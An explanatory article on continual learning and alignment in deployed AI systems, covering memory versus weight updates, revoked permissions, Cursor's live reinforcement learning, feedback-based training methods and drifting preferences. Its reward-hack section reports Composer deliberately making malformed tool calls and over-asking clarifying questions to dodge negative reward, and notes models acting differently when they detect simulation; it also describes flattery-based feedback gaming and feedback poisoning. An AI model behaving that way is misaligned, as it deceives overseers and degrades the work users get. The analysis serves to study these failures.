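# Aligning systems that learn continually from users whose preferences and permissions change

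## How deployed systems learn from users, and what can change

In artificial intelligence, continual learning is learning that continues after a system's release. Much of what the system learns from comes from users: the suggestions they accept, the answers they rate, the corrections they type, and the habits they mention in passing. Aligning a system means getting it to do what the people it serves want, within limits that protect others. With continual learning, this work is never finished, because both the system and its users keep changing. Users come to want different things and withdraw permissions, and a few deliberately give false feedback.

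Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not learn in this way. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, divides the training of these weights into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then uses instructions paired with good responses to teach the model to answer requests rather than only continue the text. In the alignment stage, developers train the model on people's judgements of its outputs.

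That last stage often uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's policy to raise a number called the reward. The policy is the rule the model uses to choose its outputs, which for a language model is the set of probabilities it gives to possible responses. A system that learns from its users computes the reward from what they do or say. For example, a thumbs-up might count as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0.

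After training, the developer freezes the weights, tests the model and releases it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this process and explains why the freeze matters. A safety institute that tests a frozen model is testing the same model the public will use, so its findings stay valid until the next release. User feedback changes the model only when the developer collects it in bulk, trains a new version on it, tests that version and replaces the old one. Once the weights change during use, the public is no longer using the model that was tested, and the test results gradually become less valid.

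Neural networks also tend to overwrite what they have already learned. Chen and colleagues define catastrophic forgetting as a sharp fall in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. The usual goal in the field is to keep total error low across all the tasks the model has trained on. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that a model's trained refusals of harmful requests are stored in the same weights as everything else, so further learning can weaken them too.

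Some of what a model learns from users stops being true. The model should retain its knowledge of French, but it should stop relying on a user's March statement that she eats no fish if she has started to eat it by November. Chen and colleagues therefore define continual alignment as a separate problem, whose methods must reweight competing preferences from different times and cannot treat all past knowledge as equally reusable.

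### Weight updates and memory updates

What a system learns from a user can be stored in its memory or in its weights. A memory update changes text or records that the model reads later and that people can inspect and delete. A weight update changes the model's internal numbers, usually affects every user, and can't be read or deleted like a note. When ChatGPT greets a returning user by name, the software has put a stored note in front of the model without changing its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on clues tattooed on his body.

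The difference matters most when the system has learned something wrong. A wrong memory is stored somewhere specific, so someone can delete it, though this may take more than one step. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. A user who wants a fact gone has to remove the saved memory, the chat where it first came up, and any copy in the memory summary, other chats, files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

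Stored information is harder to trace to its source when the system has inferred it. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer memory system in which a background process writes a description of the user from many past conversations, so a statement in that description may have no single source. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions) whose records persist between tasks. They warn that information from a deleted record can survive in material derived from it. Across the 435 works they coded, researchers had concentrated more on storing and retrieving such records than on governing or deleting them.

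A wrong lesson in a model's weights is spread across many small changes, mixed in with everything else the model learned over the same period. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody yet knows how to remove it reliably. The provider can retrain the model without the offending data, which is expensive. It can attempt machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Or it can return to an earlier checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model's weights.

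According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company rolled back a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. A rollback is fast, but it discards, for every user, anything useful the model has learned since the checkpoint, and it depends on somebody noticing the fault early.

The effects of an update also depend on whose experience goes into it. If a system keeps what it learns from one user to that user, an error affects only that person, who is well placed to notice it and has a reason to correct it. Learning pooled across users also affects people who never gave the feedback behind it and cannot trace it. Pooling blends the contributions, so after a weight update drawn from a million conversations, no part of the change can be attributed to any one conversation.

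Current products mostly store what they learn about one user in memory and what they learn from many users in weights, but neither pairing is necessary. Agents that work as a team can share a memory, though one bad note may then mislead them all. Weights can also be specific to one customer. Chen and colleagues describe methods that freeze the original weights and add a small new set for each task. A provider that did this for each customer could undo a mistake by removing that customer's set, without changing the main model.

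### One assistant and four of its users

Suppose a company runs an assistant with many users. The assistant answers questions and keeps notes on each user. With a user's permission, it also sends email and pays bills from that user's accounts. Every night, the company uses the day's conversations and ratings to update the model weights that all users share. This assistant is hypothetical, but its features resemble those of real products.

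Ines told the assistant two years ago that she was vegetarian, and it saved a note. Lately she has been opening fish recipes. She may have changed her diet, or she may be cooking for a guest. If she has changed her diet, this is preference drift, which means a change over time in what a user wants, whatever its cause. The assistant may have contributed to the change by showing her fish recipes week after week because other users rate them well. Drift caused by the system's behaviour is called an induced preference shift.

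When Joel signed up, he agreed that the company could train on his conversations. He has now switched that setting off. This withdraws his permission to learn, meaning a user's agreement that the company may use their data to update the system. Withdrawing a permission given earlier is called a revocation. Joel's tastes have not changed. He still likes short answers, and he is happy for the assistant to keep its private notes on him. But the company has already used months of his conversations to update the shared weights.

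Hanne used to let the assistant pay her household bills, but she has cancelled that permission to act. A permission to act is a user's agreement that the system may take a kind of action, or use an account, on their behalf. She still has the habit of paying the electricity company in the first week of every month, and the assistant could predict almost to the day when she will want to make the next payment.

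Viktor sells a herbal supplement. He repeatedly asks the assistant about migraines, gives top ratings to answers that falsely call his product a cure, and marks down accurate ones. This is feedback poisoning, in which a user supplies ratings or interactions in order to teach the system something false or harmful. Viktor has given the company permission to train on his ratings and wants it to use them, but that permission doesn't make them reliable, and the company should not trust them.

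The model can also be at fault. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In feedback gaming, a kind of reward hacking, the model influences or deceives the person who gives the feedback. For example, training might teach the assistant to flatter people because flattered people press the thumbs-up button.

The cases of Ines and Hanne call for different treatment, although they look alike from inside the software because in both a stored record no longer matches what the user wants. A preference is a fact about what somebody wants. The user can state it, or the system can infer it from her behaviour, and more evidence improves the inference. The preferences that OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory should follow include instructions on how to respond, personal constraints such as a vegetarian diet, and implicit preferences, such as for local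 options when someone has mentioned living near San Francisco. Ines's case concerns a preference, so the system can legitimately guess what she wants or ask her.

A user gives or withdraws permission by doing something at a particular moment, and a prediction that she would agree does not replace her agreement. The assistant has no permission to make Hanne's next payment, however regular her payments are.

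The distinction is less clear when permission is implied. Since September 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has let an assistant act on "explicit or implicit agreement" about permitted actions and costs. For example, someone who asks for a table at a restaurant has implicitly agreed that the restaurant will learn her name. But this agreement comes from her request, and an explicit cancellation like Hanne's overrides anything her earlier requests might imply.

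Software can easily lose this distinction. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored preference can silently set the defaults for an action, and that a saved credential (a password or access key) can keep an account open long after the user meant the access to end. In Hanne's case, a note that she likes to pay early and a bank login that nobody deleted would be enough for the software to send the money. Ding and colleagues propose checking, among other things, what entitles each stored item to influence an action, whom and what it covers, where it came from, and whether anyone can reverse its effects. The note about paying early would fail the first check even if it were accurate.

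Real products have separate settings for these permissions, though users may not expect what each one covers. ChatGPT has memory controls and a separate switch, labelled "Improve the model for everyone", that controls training on chats from personal accounts. Turning that switch off does not delete any chats. If someone in Joel's position later rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training despite the opt-out. Disconnecting an app ends ChatGPT's future access to it but does not remove earlier conversations that used its contents.

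### Which systems learn from their users at the end of 2026

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts and products that people see, have learned from clicks, viewing time and purchases for decades. They are the most familiar case of pooled learning from behaviour.

Assistants with memory are newer. OpenAI introduced saved memories in ChatGPT in April 2024, and at first the system saved one only on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. A year later it began to draw on past chats in the background. The 2026 version also updates its entries, so a planned visit to Singapore is recorded as a past one after the date. In all these versions, what the system learns from a user is stored in that user's memory and isn't shared with other users.

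Users' conversations also change ChatGPT's weights, but more slowly. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. These improvements reach all users in separate, dated updates. One in March 2026 changed the tone and conversational flow of GPT-5.3 Instant in response to user feedback.

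Large general-purpose models still have fixed weights between releases. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, which covers the current Claude Fable 5.2, says that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier, and that a changed model gets a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation describes snapshots that let developers lock in a version so that its behaviour stays consistent. Google commits to less, saying that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change". In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not reached the most capable ("frontier") models and was probably still some way off.

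A deployed model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. Anthropic notes that changes to the systems around a model, including its safety classifiers and the software that routes requests, can cause small differences. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned on its "Extended" setting, and it did not restore the old level until February 4. A user who noticed worse answers during that period might have wrongly blamed the model's training.

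Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, comes closest to continual learning in the weights of a language model. It trains its code completion model on the suggestions that programmers accept and reject, and releases new versions throughout the day, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a new checkpoint of Cursor's coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours. Cursor still tests each checkpoint before release, so it follows the old sequence of train, freeze, test and release, but in hours instead of months. The shorter cycle keeps the training data on-policy (produced by the same version of the model that is being trained), or nearly so.

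## Turning user behaviour into model updates

A system that learns by updating its weights has to turn user actions into numbers, then use many of those numbers to change the model. Cursor described how it did this for Tab, its code completion model, in September 2025 and for its agent Composer in March 2026. In August 2026, Cursor announced that SpaceX had bought it (Cursor, 2026), and at the end of November its product became Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

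### Cursor Tab

Tab is a model built to predict a programmer's next edit. Each time she types a character or moves the cursor, it either suggests an edit, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key, or shows nothing. It handles over 400 million requests a day, which gave Jackson and colleagues plenty of evidence about which suggestions people want. They were more worried about unwanted suggestions, which break a programmer's concentration. Sometimes the code written so far doesn't determine what she will do next, and then even a perfect model should show nothing.

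One remedy is a filter. In 2022 GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small separate model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so they trained it with a policy gradient. This method lets the policy act with some randomness, records the reward that each action earns, and adjusts the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. In symbols:

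∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and J(θ) for its average reward. The state s is the programmer's current code, the action a is a suggestion (or showing nothing), and π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes that action in that state. The left side is the direction to move the weights to raise the average reward fastest. The right side shows how to estimate that direction from data. For each action the model took, we find the weight change that would make the action more likely and multiply it by the reward R. We then average the results (the E in the formula).

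Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jackson and colleagues propose a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that she accepts, −0.25 for one that she rejects, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15, so Tab should not show the second. The model isn't given p, so it has to learn from accepted and rejected suggestions when to show one. Different rewards would move the threshold. Rewards of 0.5 for an acceptance and −0.5 for a rejection, for example, would raise it to 0.5. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.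 The threshold reflects Cursor's judgement about how much interruption a useful suggestion is worth, and one shared model applies that judgement to every user.

The formula requires on-policy data. Once an update changes the weights, the recorded suggestions come from an older version of the model and the estimate no longer strictly holds. Cursor therefore has to release the new checkpoint and record how programmers respond to it before updating the model again. In September 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

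The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. Programmers therefore accepted roughly as many suggestions as before over the same number of requests (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the gain came from Tab showing fewer bad suggestions. For example, if the old accept rate was 25%, 100 suggestions from the old model would lead to 25 acceptances and 75 rejections, while the new model's 79 would lead to about 25 acceptances and 54 rejections.

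### Composer

Composer's work is harder to score than a Tab suggestion. A programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion in a second or two, but Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, and the user may react to only one of them.

Much of Composer's training takes place in copies of real coding environments. In their post on the model, Jackson and colleagues explain that a computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the agent is not. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate that person. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor turns billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from these sessions into rewards, then uses them to update all of the model's weights. Each five-hour cycle ends with tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, and the company releases the new version if no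 result is significantly worse than before.

Cursor has not published the full reward. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, would say only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a particular output. The measures in Cursor's A/B test, which compares users who receive different versions, suggest what some of those signs are. For Composer 1.5, live training raised the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Both improvements are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

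Learning from live users is also inefficient. In simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the trainer can compare the attempts. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, points out in the same interview that a real session yields only one attempt, and that a bad attempt wastes the user's time. Cassano adds that the model must already be good before this kind of training starts, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give it feedback.

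Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as agents work alone for longer, with feedback becoming rarer but clearer because the user will be judging a finished result. It may also be harder to learn from. When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it said that credit assignment, or working out which steps in a session deserve the reward, was getting harder. A session can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single score at the end reveals little about where the agent went right or wrong.

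### Two reward hacks and what they show about users

Composer acts on a codebase through tool calls, which are structured commands to do things like open a file or run a program. Some calls are malformed and can't run. Cursor at first left sessions with malformed calls out of the training data, so a malformed call could never earn a negative reward. On a task that Composer would probably fail, a real attempt had an expected reward below zero, while a malformed call had a reward of exactly zero. Training therefore made real attempts at such tasks less likely and shifted probability to other outputs, including malformed calls. Composer ended up deliberately making malformed calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

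Tab's reward has the same structure, since showing nothing earns 0 and is the better choice whenever a suggestion is worth less than 0. Cursor deliberately gave Tab this way to avoid a negative reward, but the one in Composer was accidental, and Cursor removed it by counting broken calls as negative examples.

In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could lose reward for bad code but not for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became a disadvantage, however many questions Composer asked. Without a fix, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

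Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any step between the user's keystroke and the final reward may contain a flaw. But they argue that hacks are also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark exposes the cheating. Real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it produces a better model by definition.

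That last claim is true, but it assumes that the reward captures what users want. Cursor's reward comes from what users do, which is only evidence of what they want. The two hacks don't give the argument much support. In the first, users could presumably see that a broken tool call had failed, but the training pipeline discarded their reactions. In the second, each clarifying question could look reasonable by itself, and the problem showed up in a statistic across all sessions.

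Live training removes one kind of cheating because it uses real users instead of a simulation. Cassano says models sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production.

So the argument holds for failures that users notice in time, if their reaction reaches the reward. A programmer will undo an edit that breaks the program that afternoon, but an edit that works and opens a security hole nobody finds for six months stays in the codebase and counts as a success, and training makes similar edits more likely. Outside programming, users often can't quickly check an answer. Someone with migraines may thank the assistant for confident but mistaken advice, and when a model manipulates the people who rate it, their approval can be part of the failure.

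### Learning from single ratings

Chat assistants often get simpler feedback than this, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer. The leading training methods of 2023 could not use such ratings directly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), for example, needs two answers to the same request and a label for the better one, but a user who rates an answer has usually seen only one.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced, works with single ratings. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. KTO begins by measuring how much more likely a rated answer y to a request x has become during training:

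r = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model it started from. KTO then gives the answer a value v, which depends on the rating:

Thumbs-up: v = λ₊ · σ( β(r − z₀) )

Thumbs-down: v = λ₋ · σ( β(z₀ − r) )

Training minimises the loss, which is the average of λ₊ − v over the answers users liked and λ₋ − v over those they disliked. The weights λ₊ and λ₋ set how much each kind of rating counts. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly it levels off. The reference point z₀ measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, averaged across all the answers it might give.

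In a simple example, β and both weights are 1 (β is usually nearer 0.1). At the start, r and z₀ are both 0, and every rating has a loss of 0.5. Suppose training then doubles the probability of one answer, raising r to 0.69, while z₀ rises to 0.1. The loss for that answer falls to about 0.36 if the user liked it and rises to about 0.64 if she didn't. If the model makes liked answers more likely by changing its behaviour wholesale, the reference point z₀ rises along with r and the loss barely improves. To reduce the loss substantially, the model has to learn what distinguishes the liked answers.

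KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. It also worked on imbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples and weighted each remaining one about 13 times as heavily as a bad one, and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters still did better than one trained with DPO on the full dataset. This matters for products whose users complain more than they praise. But the researchers used existing datasets, mostly of paired preferences that they had split into single labels, and left training on live data to future work.

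KTO tolerates some mistaken ratings because σ is nearly flat at both ends, so a rating that clashes strongly with the model's current behaviour has almost no effect on the weights. Such a rating is often a misclick or a wrong label, but it may also be correct and hard to learn from, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge. I expect these correct but hard-to-learn ratings to include some from users whose wishes have changed.

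When people disagree about which of two answers is better, KTO's default settings favour the majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that this conflicts with many theories of fairness. It could also make people's preferences more alike, since the models people use influence their tastes.

### Learning from written follow-ups

Developers can often learn what was wrong with an answer from the user's next message, but not from a thumbs-down. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. It found that in 26.51% of the messages the user was trying again with some feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint, and that only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

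Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI) uses these conversations in two ways. The first is user-guided rewriting. When a user replies to an answer, for example by asking for more statistics, the model rewrites the answer to take the reply into account, and training treats the rewrite as better than the original. A reward model, which scores answers, removes rewrites that are worse than the originals. The second is for requests that drew no feedback. A language model summarises the user's past conversations in a short "persona", the model being trained writes 64 candidate answers, and the reward model picks the best and worst for that persona.

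Jin and colleagues tested both versions on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using OpenAI's o3 to compare its answers with ChatGPT's originals. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before training, 52.0% after training on rewrites, and 51.3% after training with persona-based rewards. Ten human judges also preferred both trained models to the original Llama, in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons respectively.

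In a control experiment, the model wrote new answers from scratch without seeing the users' feedback or its first attempt, and the win rate still reached 46.3%. About 14 of the 20 points gained therefore didn't depend on what users had written. Much of the gain seems to have come from the reward model. When Jin and colleagues left out the quality filtering, user-guided rewriting gained only 2.5 points.

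*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also drew on WildChat but counted feedback differently, finding it in about 12.8% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations. GPT-4 looked for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and of dissatisfaction, such as a request to revise, and summarised what the user seemed to want. A model then used that summary to write the preferred answer in each pair, producing 20,281 examples. Training on the version with GPT-4's answers raised the score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions. A comparable dataset in which GPT-4 chose the better answers, with no users involved, raised it to 32.5%, so the advantage of using real feedback was a modest 2.4 percentage points.

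The software can also mislabel whether users are satisfied. Shi and colleagues measured how well GPT-4's labels agreed with those of human annotators, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the agreement between humans. The lower score matters more here because dissatisfied conversations outnumbered satisfied ones by about five to two.

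Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that knowing what a user objected to, as well as that she objected, helped on short test questions but not on longer and more complex ones. For difficult requests, a follow-up may be useful mainly for identifying which answers failed. Researchers are still looking for ways to learn more from the text of follow-ups. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), for example, trains a model towards the answer it would have given had it already seen the follow-up. RLHI and WildFeedback both learned from stored conversations. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from a live feedback loop, but they haven't tested one.

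### What each kind of signal misses

| Signal | Delayed harm | Silent users | Acceptance out of convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and edits | Misses harm that appears after the system has counted a success | Misses few active users, because ordinary use leaves a trace | Counts it as approval |
| Ratings | Misses harm that appears after the user has rated the answer | Misses everyone who doesn't bother to rate | Usually misses it, because settling for an answer requires no rating |
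| Written follow-ups | Misses harm that appears after the conversation ends | Misses people who leave without replying, whether content or fed up | Misses it, because a user who settles for a poor answer has no reason to write |

Convenience particularly affects clicks. A programmer may accept a half-right suggestion because correcting it is quicker than typing the whole line. In the Tab example, that earns a reward of 0.75, the same as a perfect suggestion. Checking whether the suggested code survives is a better measure because her corrections would count against the suggestion, although code can also survive because nobody has looked at it.

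Ratings are more deliberate, and they can be very predictable. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta, describes a reward model trained on the "Love" reactions that users leave on a chatbot's messages. Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions from live users. But the paper warns that this score mainly captures positive tone, and recommends using it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

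Silence is hard to interpret in any of these systems. RLHI tries to learn from people who give no feedback on a request by using personas, but this replaces the missing reaction with a reward model's prediction. Permission settings also make some users silent. Joel has opted out of training, so his preference for short answers no longer counts towards the shared model. If people who opt out differ from those who don't, the model will gradually shift to suit those who stay.

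Combining signals helps with some of these gaps. Cursor's A/B test tracks both whether edits stay in the code and whether users send dissatisfied messages, so a user who never complains still leaves evidence in the code. Neither measure detects harm that appears later, so developers have to go back and check old outputs to find it.

The signals also differ in how much they reveal about a user's reasons. Ines's click on a fish recipe doesn't show why she opened it, but a message saying "I eat fish now" does.

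## Following preferences that drift

A message saying "I eat fish now" is good evidence on the day Ines sends it, but it can go out of date just as her vegetarian note did. A system that follows a changing user therefore has to discard old evidence. If it does this too slowly, it acts on preferences the user no longer has, but if it does it too quickly, it has little evidence left and reacts to every stray click. Online learning theory, which studies systems that make one decision at a time and learn from each result, puts a limit on how well any system can handle this trade-off.

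### The cost of keeping up

The standard model is the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, the system chooses one of K options, such as kinds of recipe to suggest, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It observes the reward only for the option it chose. Regret is the difference between the system's expected total reward and that of an ideal competitor. For static regret, the competitor chooses the single best option in hindsight and keeps it for every round, while for dynamic regret it chooses the best option in each round.

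Suppose Ines accepts 80% of vegetarian suggestions and 20% of fish suggestions for 50 rounds, and then the rates swap for another 50. Either option alone would earn 50 acceptances on average. A system that only suggests vegetarian recipes therefore has zero static regret, although it served her badly half the time. A competitor that switched to fish at the right moment would earn 80, so the system's dynamic regret is 30. Dynamic regret is the more useful measure for users whose preferences change.

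Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out how low dynamic regret can go. They limit the total change to an amount V, which adds up, round by round, the largest change in any option's average reward. One jump of 0.6 uses as much of this budget as 600 steps of 0.001. Whatever the system does, some pattern of change within the budget will cause a regret of at least the order of:

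(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

Besbes and colleagues also give a method that achieves this rate, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of K. For a fixed number of options, the best achievable regret therefore grows as V^(1/3) · T^(2/3). If the same total change is spread over eight times as many rounds, regret rises fourfold, so the average loss per round halves. But if users keep changing at a steady pace, V grows in proportion to T, and so does regret, which means the system keeps losing about the same amount per round however long it runs.

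A rough calculation shows where the exponents come from. Suppose the system estimates each option's value from the last W rounds. Random error in the estimate shrinks as 1/√W. If change is evenly spread, the estimate is also out of date by roughly WV/T, the amount of change in W rounds. A longer memory reduces the first error and increases the second. They balance when W = (T/V)^(2/3). Each error is then (V/T)^(1/3), which adds up to V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) over T rounds. The proof that no method can do better relies on a similar balance. In the proof, an opponent divides the rounds into batches and secretly picks a new best option for each batch, with an advantage just too small for the system to detect before the batch ends.

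A sliding window uses only the last W rounds. Discounting keeps all the evidence but multiplies its weight by a number slightly below 1 in every round. A third approach is to start from scratch at regular intervals. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) showed that all three can achieve the best possible rate of growth. Choosing between them therefore matters less than choosing how fast to forget, and the right speed depends on V, which a company can't know in advance.

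Forgetting also creates a need to experiment. If the assistant stops suggesting fish because Ines rejected it in March, her clicks on other recipes may never reveal that she has changed her mind. The assistant has to suggest fish again occasionally, even though each suggestion may be wasted.

### A worked example

Suppose the assistant keeps a running estimate m of how likely a user is to accept some option. After each suggestion it records x, which is 1 if she accepts and 0 if she doesn't, and updates the estimate:

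new m = m + a(x − m)

This is an exponential average, which discounts a result from n interactions ago to (1 − a)ⁿ times the weight of the latest one. A higher a makes the system learn and forget faster. Suppose the estimate is correct on average until the user's true liking for an option jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. If the assistant keeps showing her the option, the expected error after n more interactions is 0.6(1 − a)ⁿ.

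| | a = 0.1 | a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions until the expected error is below 0.1 | 18 | 179 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate once it has settled | 0.09 | 0.03 |

At one suggestion a day, the fast learner needs two and a half weeks to catch up and the slow one needs six months. But the fast learner's estimate has about three times the noise, which affects its choices even when the user's preferences are stable. If a user likes one option at 0.8 and another at 0.7, the fast learner ranks them in the wrong order roughly a quarter of the time, compared with about 1% for the slow learner.

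Using a sliding window requires the same choice. A window of 19 interactions is as noisy as the exponential average with a = 0.1, but its expected error falls below 0.1 after 16 interactions, compared with 18 for the average.

### Old labels and old reference models

Training methods for language models usually ignore when a preference was given. DPO, which learns from comparisons between pairs of answers, gives a comparison the same weight whether a user made it last week or two years ago. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) discounts older comparisons by multiplying each one's contribution to the loss by γ, a number below 1, once for every time step since it was made.

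Suppose a company collects ten comparisons a month for 20 months, and users prefer formal answers for the first 12 months and casual ones for the last eight. Plain DPO gives equal weight to the 120 labels for formal answers and the 80 for casual ones, so it learns that people prefer formal answers 60% of the time. If each label's weight is multiplied by γ = 0.9 for every month of age, the labels for casual answers carry about 65% of the total weight, and the model learns to favour casual answers.

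Son and colleagues simulated drift by labelling data first with one reward model and then with another. The discounted method did significantly better than plain DPO when preferences changed, and equally well when they didn't. The method produced a fixed model from stored data, so these experiments don't show how it would perform when learning continually from live feedback.

Even with perfect discounting, old preferences can survive in the reference model. This is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, and the training penalises the new model for moving too far from it. The penalty helps to preserve abilities and behaviour that the developer wants to keep. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to request x, and τ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy satisfies:

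π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / τ )

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and π_ref is the reference model's policy. Son and colleagues let the reward change over time but keep the reference fixed. Suppose the reference reflects users' older preferences and gives formal answers 90% of the time and casual ones 10%, while 73% of today's users prefer casual answers. In DPO's model of preferences, casual answers then have a reward advantage of 1. With τ = 1, the odds of a casual answer are (0.1/0.9) × e ≈ 0.30, so the new model gives one only 23% of the time, even though the reward reflects current preferences.

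With a weaker penalty, τ = 0.1, the reward easily outweighs the reference model's bias toward formal answers. But if the reference model gave casual answers only one time in a million, the new model would still give them only about 2% of the time.

The developer could also replace the reference with the latest model before each round of training. In the example with τ = 1, this would raise the share of casual answers from 23% to 45% in the second round and 69% in the third. However, the penalty would then limit only how far the model moves in each round, so over many rounds the model could lose the behaviour that the original reference was meant to preserve.

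### Learning from the user's next message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* uses the current model as its own teacher, so no old reference holds back the update. The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), starts after the user has replied to an answer. The software shows the model the original conversation again, this time with the user's reply included as a hint. It then measures how likely the model now finds each token of its original answer. For token number i, the score is:

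A_i = log[ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, o is the user's reply, and y_<i is the part of the answer before the token. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. For example, suppose the model starts an email with "Hey", which it had given a 20% probability, and the user replies by asking for a formal tone. If the probability falls to 2% when the model is also given that reply, the score is log(0.02/0.20) ≈ −2.3, and training makes "Hey" less likely in similar emails.

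This scores each token separately, whereas a rating gives one score for the whole answer. It also limits learning from irrelevant replies. For example, when a user asked for an email and then asked about 27 × 4, the scores for the email's tokens were close to zero.

The first test of changing preferences used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to summarise posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. In another run, the user's preference flipped after 250 interactions, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned.

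A third test gave the larger Qwen3-8B three mutually compatible preferences in succession, for 500 interactions each. They concerned emojis, filler praise, and long or heavily formatted answers. The model learned each new preference and kept the earlier ones.

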